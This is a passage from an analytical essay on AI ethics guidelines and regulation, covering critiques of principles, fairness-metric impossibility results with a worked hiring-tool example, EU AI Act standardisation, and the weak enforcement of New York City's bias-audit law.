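Mittelstadt wrote this in 2019 and accepted that the principles would succeed if they led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards the people AI affects. The AI Act only partly meets this condition. It imposes legal duties on providers, backed by fines, which addresses much of the complaint about accountability. But it does not require a vendor to put applicants' interests before those of its customers or shareholders, and most of the technical standards needed to put its principles into practice are still missing.

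### How British medicine tied ethics to law

The institutions that Mittelstadt admires are newer than they look. *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (Delacroix and Wagner, 2021) describes how British doctors acquired them. For much of the twentieth century, the profession's own bodies made little use of any power they had to regulate doctors. Until 1995 the General Medical Council, which registers doctors, mainly listed the kinds of misconduct for which doctors could lose their registration. It then began to publish guidance on what good practice requires.

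The courts had meanwhile given professional opinion legal force. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the doctor's actions as proper, even if other doctors disagree. Judges therefore did not have to define good medicine. Critics such as Charles Foster and José Miola objected that this left ethical questions to the doctors whom the law should control. The sociologist Terence Johnson had argued in 1972 that a profession serves itself when it defines both what the public needs and how to meet that need.

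Delacroix and Wagner think the remedy is to let outsiders help write and apply professional standards. Their example is England, where the tribunals that review the long-term detention of psychiatric patients must include lay members. The law creates the tribunals and the patients' rights, and leaves room for professional judgement within that framework.

A Bolam test for AI would currently protect many careless vendors. Suppose a vendor never checked whether its hiring tool scored women lower than men. A court would ask whether a responsible body of developers accepts this omission, and if most vendors skip the check, the court might well find that one does. Courts can safely defer to a profession only if it has demanding standards and the law can overrule those standards. Delacroix and Wagner accept this, and say their proposal presupposes "robust top-down regulation".

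Quebec's experience suggests that creating an AI profession will be difficult. In 2019 its government introduced Bill 29, which proposed extending the licensing of engineers to some computer systems. A coalition that included Microsoft, the AI company Element AI and an association of freelance IT workers lobbied against the plan and suggested certifying "critical software" instead. Delacroix and Wagner support licensing in principle, but they think the bill was so broad that it could have covered almost any computing system. They would start with a few dangerous uses, such as software that targets voters in election campaigns. Mittelstadt would also start with high-risk products, such as facial recognition for the police.

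### Munn's charge of uselessness

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, makes a broader attack and calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless.

He considers ethical principles meaningless because a company can interpret them to suit a product it has already planned. A declaration drafted in Montreal calls for AI to promote the well-being of "all sentient creatures", but computing produces carbon emissions, so a system can benefit people while harming other animals. Even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as a contribution to sustainability.

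Munn calls ethical principles "isolated" because they enter an industry that otherwise ignores ethics. He points to sexism and racism in technology companies, and to computing degrees that leave ethics out or cover it only in the last few classes. He thinks most developers overlook ethics because ethical questions do not come up in their work, rather than because they have decided to reject it.

Munn's example of toothlessness is the council of outside experts that Google set up in 2019 to review its AI work. The council had no power to stop a project. Staff and the public criticised its membership and remit, and Google dissolved it just over a week after setting it up.

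Munn also argues that work on principles takes money and expertise away from better projects. Some are broader, such as asking how AI adds to existing oppression and consulting the groups that suffer most from it. Others are narrower and concern accuracy and auditing. For example, researchers found that the usual test sets for facial analysis software were mostly light-skinned faces. They built one balanced by sex and skin type and used it to show that the software made more mistakes on people with darker skin. Munn wants lawsuits, fines and bans to back up this kind of work.

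However, Munn gives no figures for the resources that principles have diverted, and the people who draft a charter may not have been able to build a better dataset. His alternatives also depend on principles more than he admits. In one auditing method he recommends, developers check at each stage how well a product matches their organisation's principles. An auditor who finds that a hiring tool selects 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women needs some standard to judge whether the difference is acceptable. Transparency, another of his aims, was already the most common principle in the guidelines he criticises. Anna Jobin and colleagues found it in 73 of the 84 documents they surveyed in 2019.

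A guideline can also be precise without defining fairness. It could require the vendor to choose a definition, publish it and report how the tool performs against it. Anyone could then check whether the vendor had complied. But the vendor would probably choose a definition that its product already satisfied.

### Whether principles change conduct

Munn's best evidence comes from studies of developers. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make decisions in fictional cases. Participants who were told to consider the ACM's code of ethics made much the same decisions as the control group. In another study, Ville Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed people at five companies developing AI. They all said that ethics was important but that their development practices did not take it into account.

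The first study shows that reading a code once has little effect, but not what happens when a company trains its staff in a code for years and punishes breaches. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier research) on what makes people behave unethically at work. It found that simply having a code made no detectable difference, but that codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

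This result supports the critics' demand for enforcement, but it also gives principles a role that rules cannot easily fill. The law can require a doctor to obtain a patient's consent to an operation, but a doctor who thinks that doctors know best may just get a signature. One who believes that patients should decide for themselves will make sure that the patient understands the choice. Similarly, a developer who cares about fairness may investigate an odd pattern in a hiring tool's scores even though no rule covers it.

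The company may not let the developer act on the discovery. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) studied Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and uses "ethics suppression" to describe ethical review that exists but loses its influence on decisions. A review team may be able to advise but not to block a release. A shorter development cycle leaves the team less time, and responsibility may be split among lawyers, engineers and policy staff until nobody is clearly responsible. Frimpong blames competition for much of this. The study relies on public documents and reports, which cannot show what the companies would have decided with less competition. Frimpong also accepts that some organisations keep strong ethical oversight under pressure.

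### Ethics washing

Suppression can happen even in a company whose managers sincerely support ethical review. "Ethics washing" is a more serious accusation, because it means adopting ethical language mainly for appearances. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, compares it to getting "a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor". According to *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, ethics then improves a company's reputation without binding the company.

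Critics add that companies adopt ethical principles to prevent regulation. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, calls ethics the new "industry self-regulation". He describes a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for this. A company that follows its own principles can thus distract attention from whether it obeys the law.

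Wagner makes a similar complaint about public bodies. The European Commission planned to base its ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and he asks why it did not simply call for those rights to be enforced. If an employer rejects a woman because of her sex, she can already sue under discrimination law, but she cannot sue under a guideline that tells developers to be fair. Such a guideline may even give developers the impression that fairness is optional. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group, called the resulting guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague".

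To separate serious commitments from empty ones, Wagner proposes six minimum conditions:

- People with a stake in the technology take part early and regularly.
- Someone independent oversees the process.
- The organisation explains how it reaches its decisions.
- It keeps a stable list of standards and justifies its choice of values.
- It does not use ethics as a substitute for human rights.
- It states how its commitments relate to the law and what happens if the two conflict.

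A vendor that merely announces on its website that it "values fairness" meets none of these conditions.

The evidence that companies use ethics to forestall law is mixed. Delacroix and Wagner believe that this is the real purpose of corporate ethics boards. But they also note that Microsoft and Facebook have publicly called for more regulation, and it is hard to know whether such calls are sincere. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics. The EU's guidelines did not replace legislation, since the Commission proposed the AI Act two years later and drew on the guidelines in writing it. Ethics may still have delayed or weakened the law, but that is much harder to measure.

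A company's wish to avoid regulation can also be useful. Chesterman observes that industries may invest in self-regulation because they fear something stricter. He cites the law professor Tim Wu, who suggests that regulators of fast-changing industries use this fear by asking informally for compliance and threatening formal rules. If a company responds by fixing its hiring tool, applicants benefit whatever its motives. But the regulator must be willing to impose formal rules if the company only writes a new charter.

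Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against dismissing moral argument because companies misuse the word "ethics". Recent critics want a different kind of ethics. Harcourt argues that condemning AI can be a way of excusing ourselves, since its faults are ours. For example, a hiring tool that prefers men learned to do so from recruiters. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, wants ethics to become political and to stop locating moral decisions in the individual. Existing guidelines barely cover these matters because they usually take the arrival of AI for granted. Alpsancar (2023), in *What is AI Ethics?*, notes that they therefore tend to neglect the option of not building a system.

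### Critics who want more law and critics who want less

Mittelstadt, Munn, Wagner, and Delacroix and Wagner all attack guidelines because they want something more binding, whether licences, penalties or legislation. They would regard the repeal of the AI Act as a step backwards unless something stronger replaced it.

Other critics of the same guidelines want fewer rules for AI. *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, a University of Southampton law school blog post, argues that existing law makes many of these guidelines redundant. Data protection law, for example, already prohibits some uses of personal data to train models. Where the law permits a use, the post argues, calling it unethical is a weak reason to intervene. In 2016 the US National Science and Technology Council also opposed broad regulation of AI research and practice.

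Héder (2020), in *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines*, proposes testing guidelines for redundancy by replacing "AI systems" with "water boilers". The EU guideline that AI systems should "neither cause nor exacerbate harm" makes as much sense for boilers. Héder concludes that only transparency and human oversight are specific to AI. He supports guidelines, but reminds their drafters that rules can protect established companies from competitors, and that delaying a life-saving product can lead to deaths.

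Chesterman takes a position between the two groups. He thinks people often exaggerate the need for new rules, and he would leave most commercial risks to existing liability law. But he believes two kinds of case require new law instead of ethics. Some uses, such as letting a machine decide to kill, are wrong even if they produce good results. And some public decisions are legitimate only if an official makes them and can answer for them politically, so a government should not hand them to software, however accurate it is. He accepts that a government may wait while a danger is still unclear, provided it watches developments and prepares in the meantime.

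People who believe that AI cannot be regulated can quote Mittelstadt and Munn on how vague and weakly enforced the guidelines are, but the two defects support different conclusions. Weak enforcement is a reason to pass a law, since a legislature can add the penalties that a guideline lacks. Vagueness is a more serious problem, because a statute can be just as vague as a guideline. A vendor facing a fine for "unfairness" still doesn't know what the word requires.

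Engineers once solved this problem for boilers. According to Héder, an American engineering association devised a boiler code in 1884, and lawmakers enacted it in 1907, technical details included. The code saved many lives and did not seriously hinder progress, although its opponents had feared it would. But inspectors could measure a boiler's pressure in pounds per square inch, while fairness has no comparable measure. Courts can enforce a duty without one, as they do with the duty of care. But unless someone can express fairness as a number, a vendor that wants to know before release whether its hiring tool is fair enough would have to wait for the courts to decide.

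## Turning fairness and accuracy into measurable requirements

Computer scientists have proposed many numerical measures of fairness, but the AI Act prescribes none of them. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, argue that this gap creates enough legal risk to deter investment. They worked from the Commission's 2021 proposal, but Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, points out that the final Act does not define "bias" either.

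Critics of binding ethical duties add that disagreement about the right measure is permanent, because mathematicians have proved that the main ones conflict.

### Four ways to measure one hiring tool

A hypothetical tool recommends applicants for interview. 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. Group A has 500 qualified applicants, a base rate of 50 per cent, and Group B has 200, a base rate of 20 per cent. The tool recommends 400 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants from Group A, and 160 qualified and 40 unqualified applicants from Group B.

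*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes four common measures of fairness. This tool satisfies two and fails the other two.

| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | Share of recommended applicants who are qualified (precision) | 80% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends (detection rate) | 80% | 80% |
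| Predictive equality | Share of unqualified applicants whom the tool recommends (false positive rate) | 20% | 5% |
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants whom the tool recommends | 50% | 20% |

Equal precision means that a recommendation is equally reliable for applicants from either group. Equal error rates mean that the tool fails to recommend the same share of qualified applicants in each group and recommends the same share of unqualified ones. Here it fails to recommend 20 per cent of qualified applicants in both groups, but unqualified applicants in Group A are four times as likely to get an interview as those in Group B.

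Nobody needs to have programmed a preference for Group A to produce this difference. It follows from counting the same applicants in different ways:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × detection rate

For Group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent, and for Group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a formula of this kind in 2017, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it holds for any system that sorts people into two classes. If precision and detection are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the tool never recommends an unqualified applicant.

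Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for tools that give each applicant a probability of being qualified. They required the probabilities to be calibrated, so that among applicants with a score of 70 per cent, 70 per cent really are qualified in each group. They also required qualified applicants to have the same average score in both groups, and unqualified applicants likewise. If those averages are y and x, calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal its base rate p:

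p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

x has to equal 1 − y when the base rate is 50 per cent, and a quarter of 1 − y when it is 20 per cent. Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the tool never makes a mistake.

These proofs explained a public quarrel about COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because black defendants in the data had a higher recorded rate of reoffending. Given that difference, an imperfect program whose scores were equally reliable for both groups could not also make each kind of error at the same rate in both.

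### What the proofs leave for lawmakers to decide

A law that required equality on every measure would be impossible to obey, but a tool can achieve equality on one of them, although it will do worse on others.

| Change to the tool | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Recommend 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups | At most 56% of the people recommended from Group B are qualified (200 out of 360) |
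| Recommend 5% of unqualified applicants in both groups and keep precision at 80% | The tool finds only 100 of the 500 qualified people in Group A |
| Recommend half of each group | At least 300 of the 500 people recommended from Group B are unqualified |

Some combinations of fairness requirements make the tool worthless. A lottery that interviews three in ten applicants treats both groups identically and has equal error rates, but only because it ignores qualifications. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) generalizes this by proving that, when the share of qualified people differs between groups, a developer who removes all trace of group membership from a model's data, both overall and among equally qualified people, also removes everything that helps to predict who is qualified.

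The proofs concern exact equality, but a law can allow some tolerance. If Group B's base rate were 45 per cent, its false positive rate would be about 16 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for Group A. A regulator might well accept a gap of that size.

The formula also applies to human recruiters. A recruiter with the same precision and detection rate would have the same unequal false positive rates, yet the law can still forbid recruiters to discriminate. The proofs show that someone has to decide which inequality matters most, but they give no reason to think that AI is harder to regulate than people are.

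That decision depends on how the errors affect people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that due process calls for equal false positive rates when a false positive means a court detains someone who would not have reoffended. For a medical screening test that leads to a second examination, missing a patient may be the worse error, so equal detection rates may matter more. A hiring tool resembles the screening test if a recruiter interviews everyone it recommends, because it mainly harms qualified applicants it fails to recommend. An employer might object that interviews are expensive and that precision matters more. More mathematics will not resolve this disagreement. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) observes that statistical measures offer little guidance on which trade-off to accept, because they leave out the context.

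Measures that depend on who is qualified can also mislead, because the people who recorded who was qualified may have been prejudiced. Suppose 400 members of Group B were qualified, but past managers recognised only 200 of them. The tool's official detection rate for the group would still be 80 per cent, but its real rate would be at most 50 per cent, because it recommended only 200 people from the group.

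Developers can try to correct such records by rebalancing them so that both groups appear equally qualified. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports an experiment by Sariola and colleagues in which rebalanced hiring data seemed to produce parity on the usual measures. But a gap of about 10 per cent remained when the researchers used data from audit studies, which typically send employers matched fictitious applications.

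If the law doesn't specify which measure to use, a vendor can pick the one that makes its system look fair, which Meding calls "fairness hacking". The vendor in the example could truthfully advertise equal precision and equal detection without mentioning the other two rows of the table. A legislature can prevent this by choosing the measure itself, as New York City did when it required audits of hiring tools to compare selection rates. In Colorado, however, even the term "algorithmic discrimination" was disputed.

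### Accuracy depends on value choices too

Deciding whether an AI system is accurate enough involves value choices, even though accuracy looks purely technical compared with fairness. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four such choices that a developer has to make before anyone can say whether a system meets this requirement.

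The first is which errors to count. Their example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Accuracy, in the usual technical sense, is the share of answers that are right. But melanoma is rare, so a program that always answers "no melanoma" is right nearly every time. Suppose 20 people in 10,000 have the disease, and a hospital compares that useless program with two real ones.

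| Program | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no melanoma" | 20 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Cautious program | 2 | 1,000 | 90.0% |
| Selective program | 10 | 100 | 98.9% |

The useless program is the most accurate. Of the other two, the cautious program finds eight more melanomas but raises 900 more false alarms, so anyone who considers a missed melanoma worse than about 112 false alarms should prefer it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that even setting such a ratio is controversial, because it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

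Developers also have to decide how to combine several measures. The F1 score, a popular choice, merges precision and the detection rate into a single figure. The selective program scores 0.15 and the cautious one 0.03, so a hospital that simply bought the higher-scoring program would accept the eight missed cancers without discussing them. Reporting each measure separately makes the compromise visible, though somebody must still decide how good each figure has to be.

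Third, developers choose whose data to use for testing. They often build a test set with the same proportions of men and women, or of ethnic groups, as the population. Balancing several characteristics at once takes a lot of data, but developers who check each one separately can overlook unequal treatment of people with a particular combination of characteristics. For example, a hiring tool might judge 100 people in each of four groups and recommend 60 white women, 40 white men, 40 black women and 60 black men. It would recommend half of each sex and half of each ethnic group. Only a comparison of all four groups would show that black women do worse than white women.

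Finally, someone must set the minimum score. A human expert seems a natural benchmark, but someone must still choose between an average dermatologist and the best one. The minimum also depends on what the system is used for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software replacing a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while software that adds a check to ordinary visits to a family doctor might be useful with a lower score.

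Some argue that uniform thresholds for fairness and accuracy cannot work because the EU AI Act covers too many different uses. This is persuasive against a single threshold across hiring, medicine and policing, but it does not rule out a threshold for one narrow use, such as a minimum detection rate for melanoma software. The Act also makes providers' choices of metrics easier to find, because Annex IV requires providers to list and justify those metrics and to report accuracy for particular groups of people.

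### From Article 10 to a draft standard

The Act's rule on bias shows how a moral term becomes an engineering requirement. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. The Act does not specify which measures are appropriate, but in 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards that include procedures for detecting and addressing bias.

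The resulting draft is called prEN 18283. A European working group named "Engineering aspects" is responsible for it, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards institute DIN. Bisconti and Galisai describe how such a draft becomes part of the legal system. The drafters write "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. An annex links the clauses to the legal provisions they support, and consultants appointed by the Commission examine these links. National standards bodies then comment and vote, and the standard gains legal effect only when the EU's Official Journal cites it.

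The bias standard opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano reports that the draft acknowledges that the various measures cannot all be optimised together. It sets out the following procedure for the provider:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age.
2. Choose a measure for each risk and justify the choice.
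3. Fix the tolerated margin of error before testing.
4. Record all this in a "bias profile" within the technical documentation.

The provider must test its data and the system's outputs, and show that the system is acceptable. Testing the effects on real people is only recommended. For example, the vendor of a hiring tool must examine the tool's scores but doesn't have to find out who got the jobs.

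Fixing the tolerances in advance makes fairness hacking harder, since a vendor cannot move the pass mark after a bad result. But a vendor usually learns a lot about its tool during development. The vendor in the earlier example could therefore choose equal precision, allow a difference of two percentage points and pass. It could also give a respectable justification, because employers do need reliable recommendations. Another vendor with an identical tool might choose equal false positive rates and fail.

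DIN's summary says the draft's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This makes the companies' own wishes part of the test, although "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias. Meding explains that EU law does not require intent even for direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic.

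The standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-2, will probably leave just as much to the provider. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select, measure and document performance, but doubt it will settle how many errors are acceptable, because European standards bodies usually avoid hard moral questions and scientists have reached no consensus on thresholds.

### Engineers and political questions

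Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, object that the Act hands difficult moral questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. They argue that these bodies lack the legitimacy of an elected parliament to decide for themselves what counts as unacceptable bias, but may wait for ever if they leave it to companies, campaigners and governments to agree. Davis and Schmidt also warn of a practical problem, that a vague standard gives providers little guidance while a prescriptive one will not fit the great variety of AI systems.

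Campaigners add that the committees do not represent the public. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes them as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Its researcher Bram Vranken told Euronews (2025) that standard-setting had never before been used to implement requirements on fundamental rights and fairness. The group also complained that the committees published neither minutes nor lists of participants. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is part of the code of conduct that binds all participants. But reading out that code at the start of a closed meeting does not tell outsiders who attended. The campaigners took their complaint to the European Ombudsman, who asked for more openness in November 2026.

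Supporters of standards reply that doing without them would be worse. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a legal duty to manage risk stays a general principle until someone breaks it down into tasks, documents and checks. Without a standard, every provider would invent its own proof that its product was good enough, and inspectors could not compare these proofs. A standard can require providers to state their measures, report how much the results vary and supply what an independent laboratory needs to repeat the tests. These requirements let others "hold providers accountable for the claims they make", although they do not decide what is fair.

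Bisconti and Galisai's plan to let each sector set its own thresholds would also keep the drafters of general AI standards out of some political decisions. For instance, a standard for clinical software might require a minimum detection rate, while a standard for railways would set quite different limits. This moves the decisions closer to people who know the sector, but a committee would still make them unless lawmakers or a public authority set the thresholds themselves.

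Documenting a choice opens it to challenge only if the people with reason to object can read the documentation. Napolitano notes that the bias profile stays between the provider and the authorities. Job applicants have no right to know in advance which measure the vendor chose or how large a difference it tolerates. Most vendors of hiring tools also assess their own products, so an official may never read the documentation either. Bisconti and Galisai's reply is therefore good for inspectors but weak for everyone else.

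Publishing the profile would fix much of this. Teodorescu and colleagues propose a public dashboard where companies would display several fairness measures for each protected group and show whether anyone had audited the figures. This would make it hard for a vendor to advertise two good results and leave out two bad ones. But the definitions need careful checking. Teodorescu and colleagues define one measure, equalised odds, as equality in both the detection rate and the share of qualified people overlooked. Those two figures always add up to 100 per cent, so equality in one guarantees equality in the other. The correct definition replaces the second figure with the false positive rate, and the example tool would fail that test.

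### Whether ethical terms can be measured at all

Some critics reject any attempt to turn ethical principles into measurable requirements. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Chatham House, 2023), Arthur Holland Michel argues that concepts such as fairness "cannot be codified with concrete, testable numerical metrics". People can handle borderline cases and ambiguity, whereas a computer follows mathematically defined parameters. On this view, an ethical principle stops being ethical once someone translates it into such parameters.

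Chatham House also gives practical reasons why it is difficult to draw an enforceable line between acceptable and unacceptable bias. Developers can reduce bias but never remove it, because no dataset matches the world perfectly, and some of the remaining bias is hard to quantify. Populations also change, so data that were once representative may no longer be.

The practical reasons call for tolerances and repeated testing, which regulators already use for other changing risks. The philosophical argument is right that no number captures everything people mean by fairness. *The Pokémon Theorem* similarly finds limits to what any finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify. But a law can use a number without treating it as a definition. A blood alcohol limit does not define careful driving, since a sober driver can also be dangerous, but police can enforce it and it keeps some dangerous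 drivers off the road.

Measures of bias can also make some aspects of fairness testable. Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that ETSI, a European standards organisation, published 18 measures of data quality in 2026, and that tests on real datasets revealed gender bias. This refutes the claim that nothing about fairness is testable, though it does not show that a dataset with good scores is fair.

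Regulators can also assess ethical risks without calculating a score. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a method in which EU-funded researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each fundamental right on a four-level scale. They may not average the ratings, so a benefit to one right cannot cancel out damage to another. A drawback is that two assessors may disagree in good faith about whether a risk belongs on the second or third level.

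Job advertisements on Facebook show how measurement and judgement can work together. The campaign group Global Witness placed advertisements that did not target either sex and recorded who saw them. In France, women made up 93 per cent of the audience for a preschool teaching job and 6 per cent for a mechanic's job. Facebook's owner, Meta, argued before the French equality regulator that its system merely reached the people most likely to be interested, as a sports brand does when it advertises in a sports magazine. The regulator could not tell from the percentages alone whether that was a good excuse, so it had to judge the argument itself. It ruled in October 2025 that the system discriminated, as its Dutch counterpart had in February. Meta rejected the French decision.

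## The record of AI laws in New York City, Colorado and the European Union

New York City avoided the dispute over how to measure fairness by choosing one measure and writing it into law. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 and replaced it two years later, before it applied to anyone. The EU kept its AI Act but postponed the duties for high-risk systems. A law can fail because its drafters left gaps, nobody enforced it or it had powerful opponents, and none of these need involve the technology. The three cases may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem that AI is too hard to regulate.

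### New York's bias audit

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, and then compares the groups:

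impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a job with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If a hiring tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that score applicants without selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

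A ratio of 0.8 matters because of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which American federal agencies generally treat a hiring practice as harming a group if that group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this rule or set any other minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may well be breaking discrimination law.

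The impact ratio expresses demographic parity as a fraction. It doesn't measure whether the tool chose the right people, but an auditor can calculate it without knowing who was qualified or why the model gave anyone a particular score. The model's opacity should therefore not have hindered these audits.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, who work at the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register and employers put the audits in different places on their websites. They found 116 audits in 44 reports.

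These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to manage job applications. The gap is very large, even though the two figures are not directly comparable. Some of that software only stores applications, and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

Fifty-three per cent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

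Many of the published ratios are unreliable, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Several audits had more applicants with unknown details than with known ones. To see how much this matters, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women, the selection rate for women could lie anywhere between these limits:

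lowest rate = selected / (applied + unknown) = 45 / 150 = 30%

highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown) = 95 / 150 ≈ 63%

At the lower limit the impact ratio for women is 0.6, and at the upper limit women do better than men. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were unknown, and found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

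Other audits revealed little about the hiring tool. The law lets auditors use artificial test data if there are too few real applicants, and some auditors produced the scores with a random number generator, so men and women would get similar scores however the tool rated real applicants. Auditors can also pool data from several employers. An employer may therefore publish an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants, even if it uses a stricter cut-off score than the other employers. In addition, 54 per cent of the audits reported an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the official formula, because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison.

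Auditors have also complained about New York City's rules. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) write that the law does not say where or when the data should come from. The mix of groups in some published audits made them suspect that the applicants were not New Yorkers. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which can exclude Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose requiring data from the past 12 months of hiring in New York, and having regulators re-examine a small random sample of systems in full. Their company, Eticas.ai, sells auditing software and would probably gain from stricter rules. Neither proposal would require a better understanding of neural networks.

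### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law by Wright and colleagues, 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audits for 18 employers and notices to candidates for 13.

Nobody outside the more than 370 companies can tell whether they broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two hospitals buy the same CV-ranking software. One interviews the twenty highest-ranked applicants, while the other says its recruiters give the ranking and the cover letter equal weight. Only the first hospital needs an audit, and each hospital decides for itself whether the rules cover how it uses the software.

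Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one the law does not cover. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or it may have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it, since a poor result could help rejected applicants to sue. The fine for one continuous violation cannot exceed $547,500 a year ($1,500 for each of 365 days), and a discrimination case can cost much more. Published audits therefore probably look better than a random sample of all audits would.

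This opacity comes from secrecy, not from the complexity of machine learning. The city could remove much of it by requiring every employer to register its hiring software and state how recruiters use the results, whether or not the software needs an audit.

### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints, and by June 2025 it had received few. That month, its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

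A lack of complaints proves little when applicants rarely know that software has ranked them. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". When the auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

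The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the auditors' independence and the data they had used. The department could have asked the city's technology office for help but seldom did.

According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to investigate why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits under the law and produced a fifth of the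 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

The department did not need expertise in AI to answer a telephone or read a published table, and the same failures would have weakened a law on restaurant hygiene just as much.

### Colorado's duty of care

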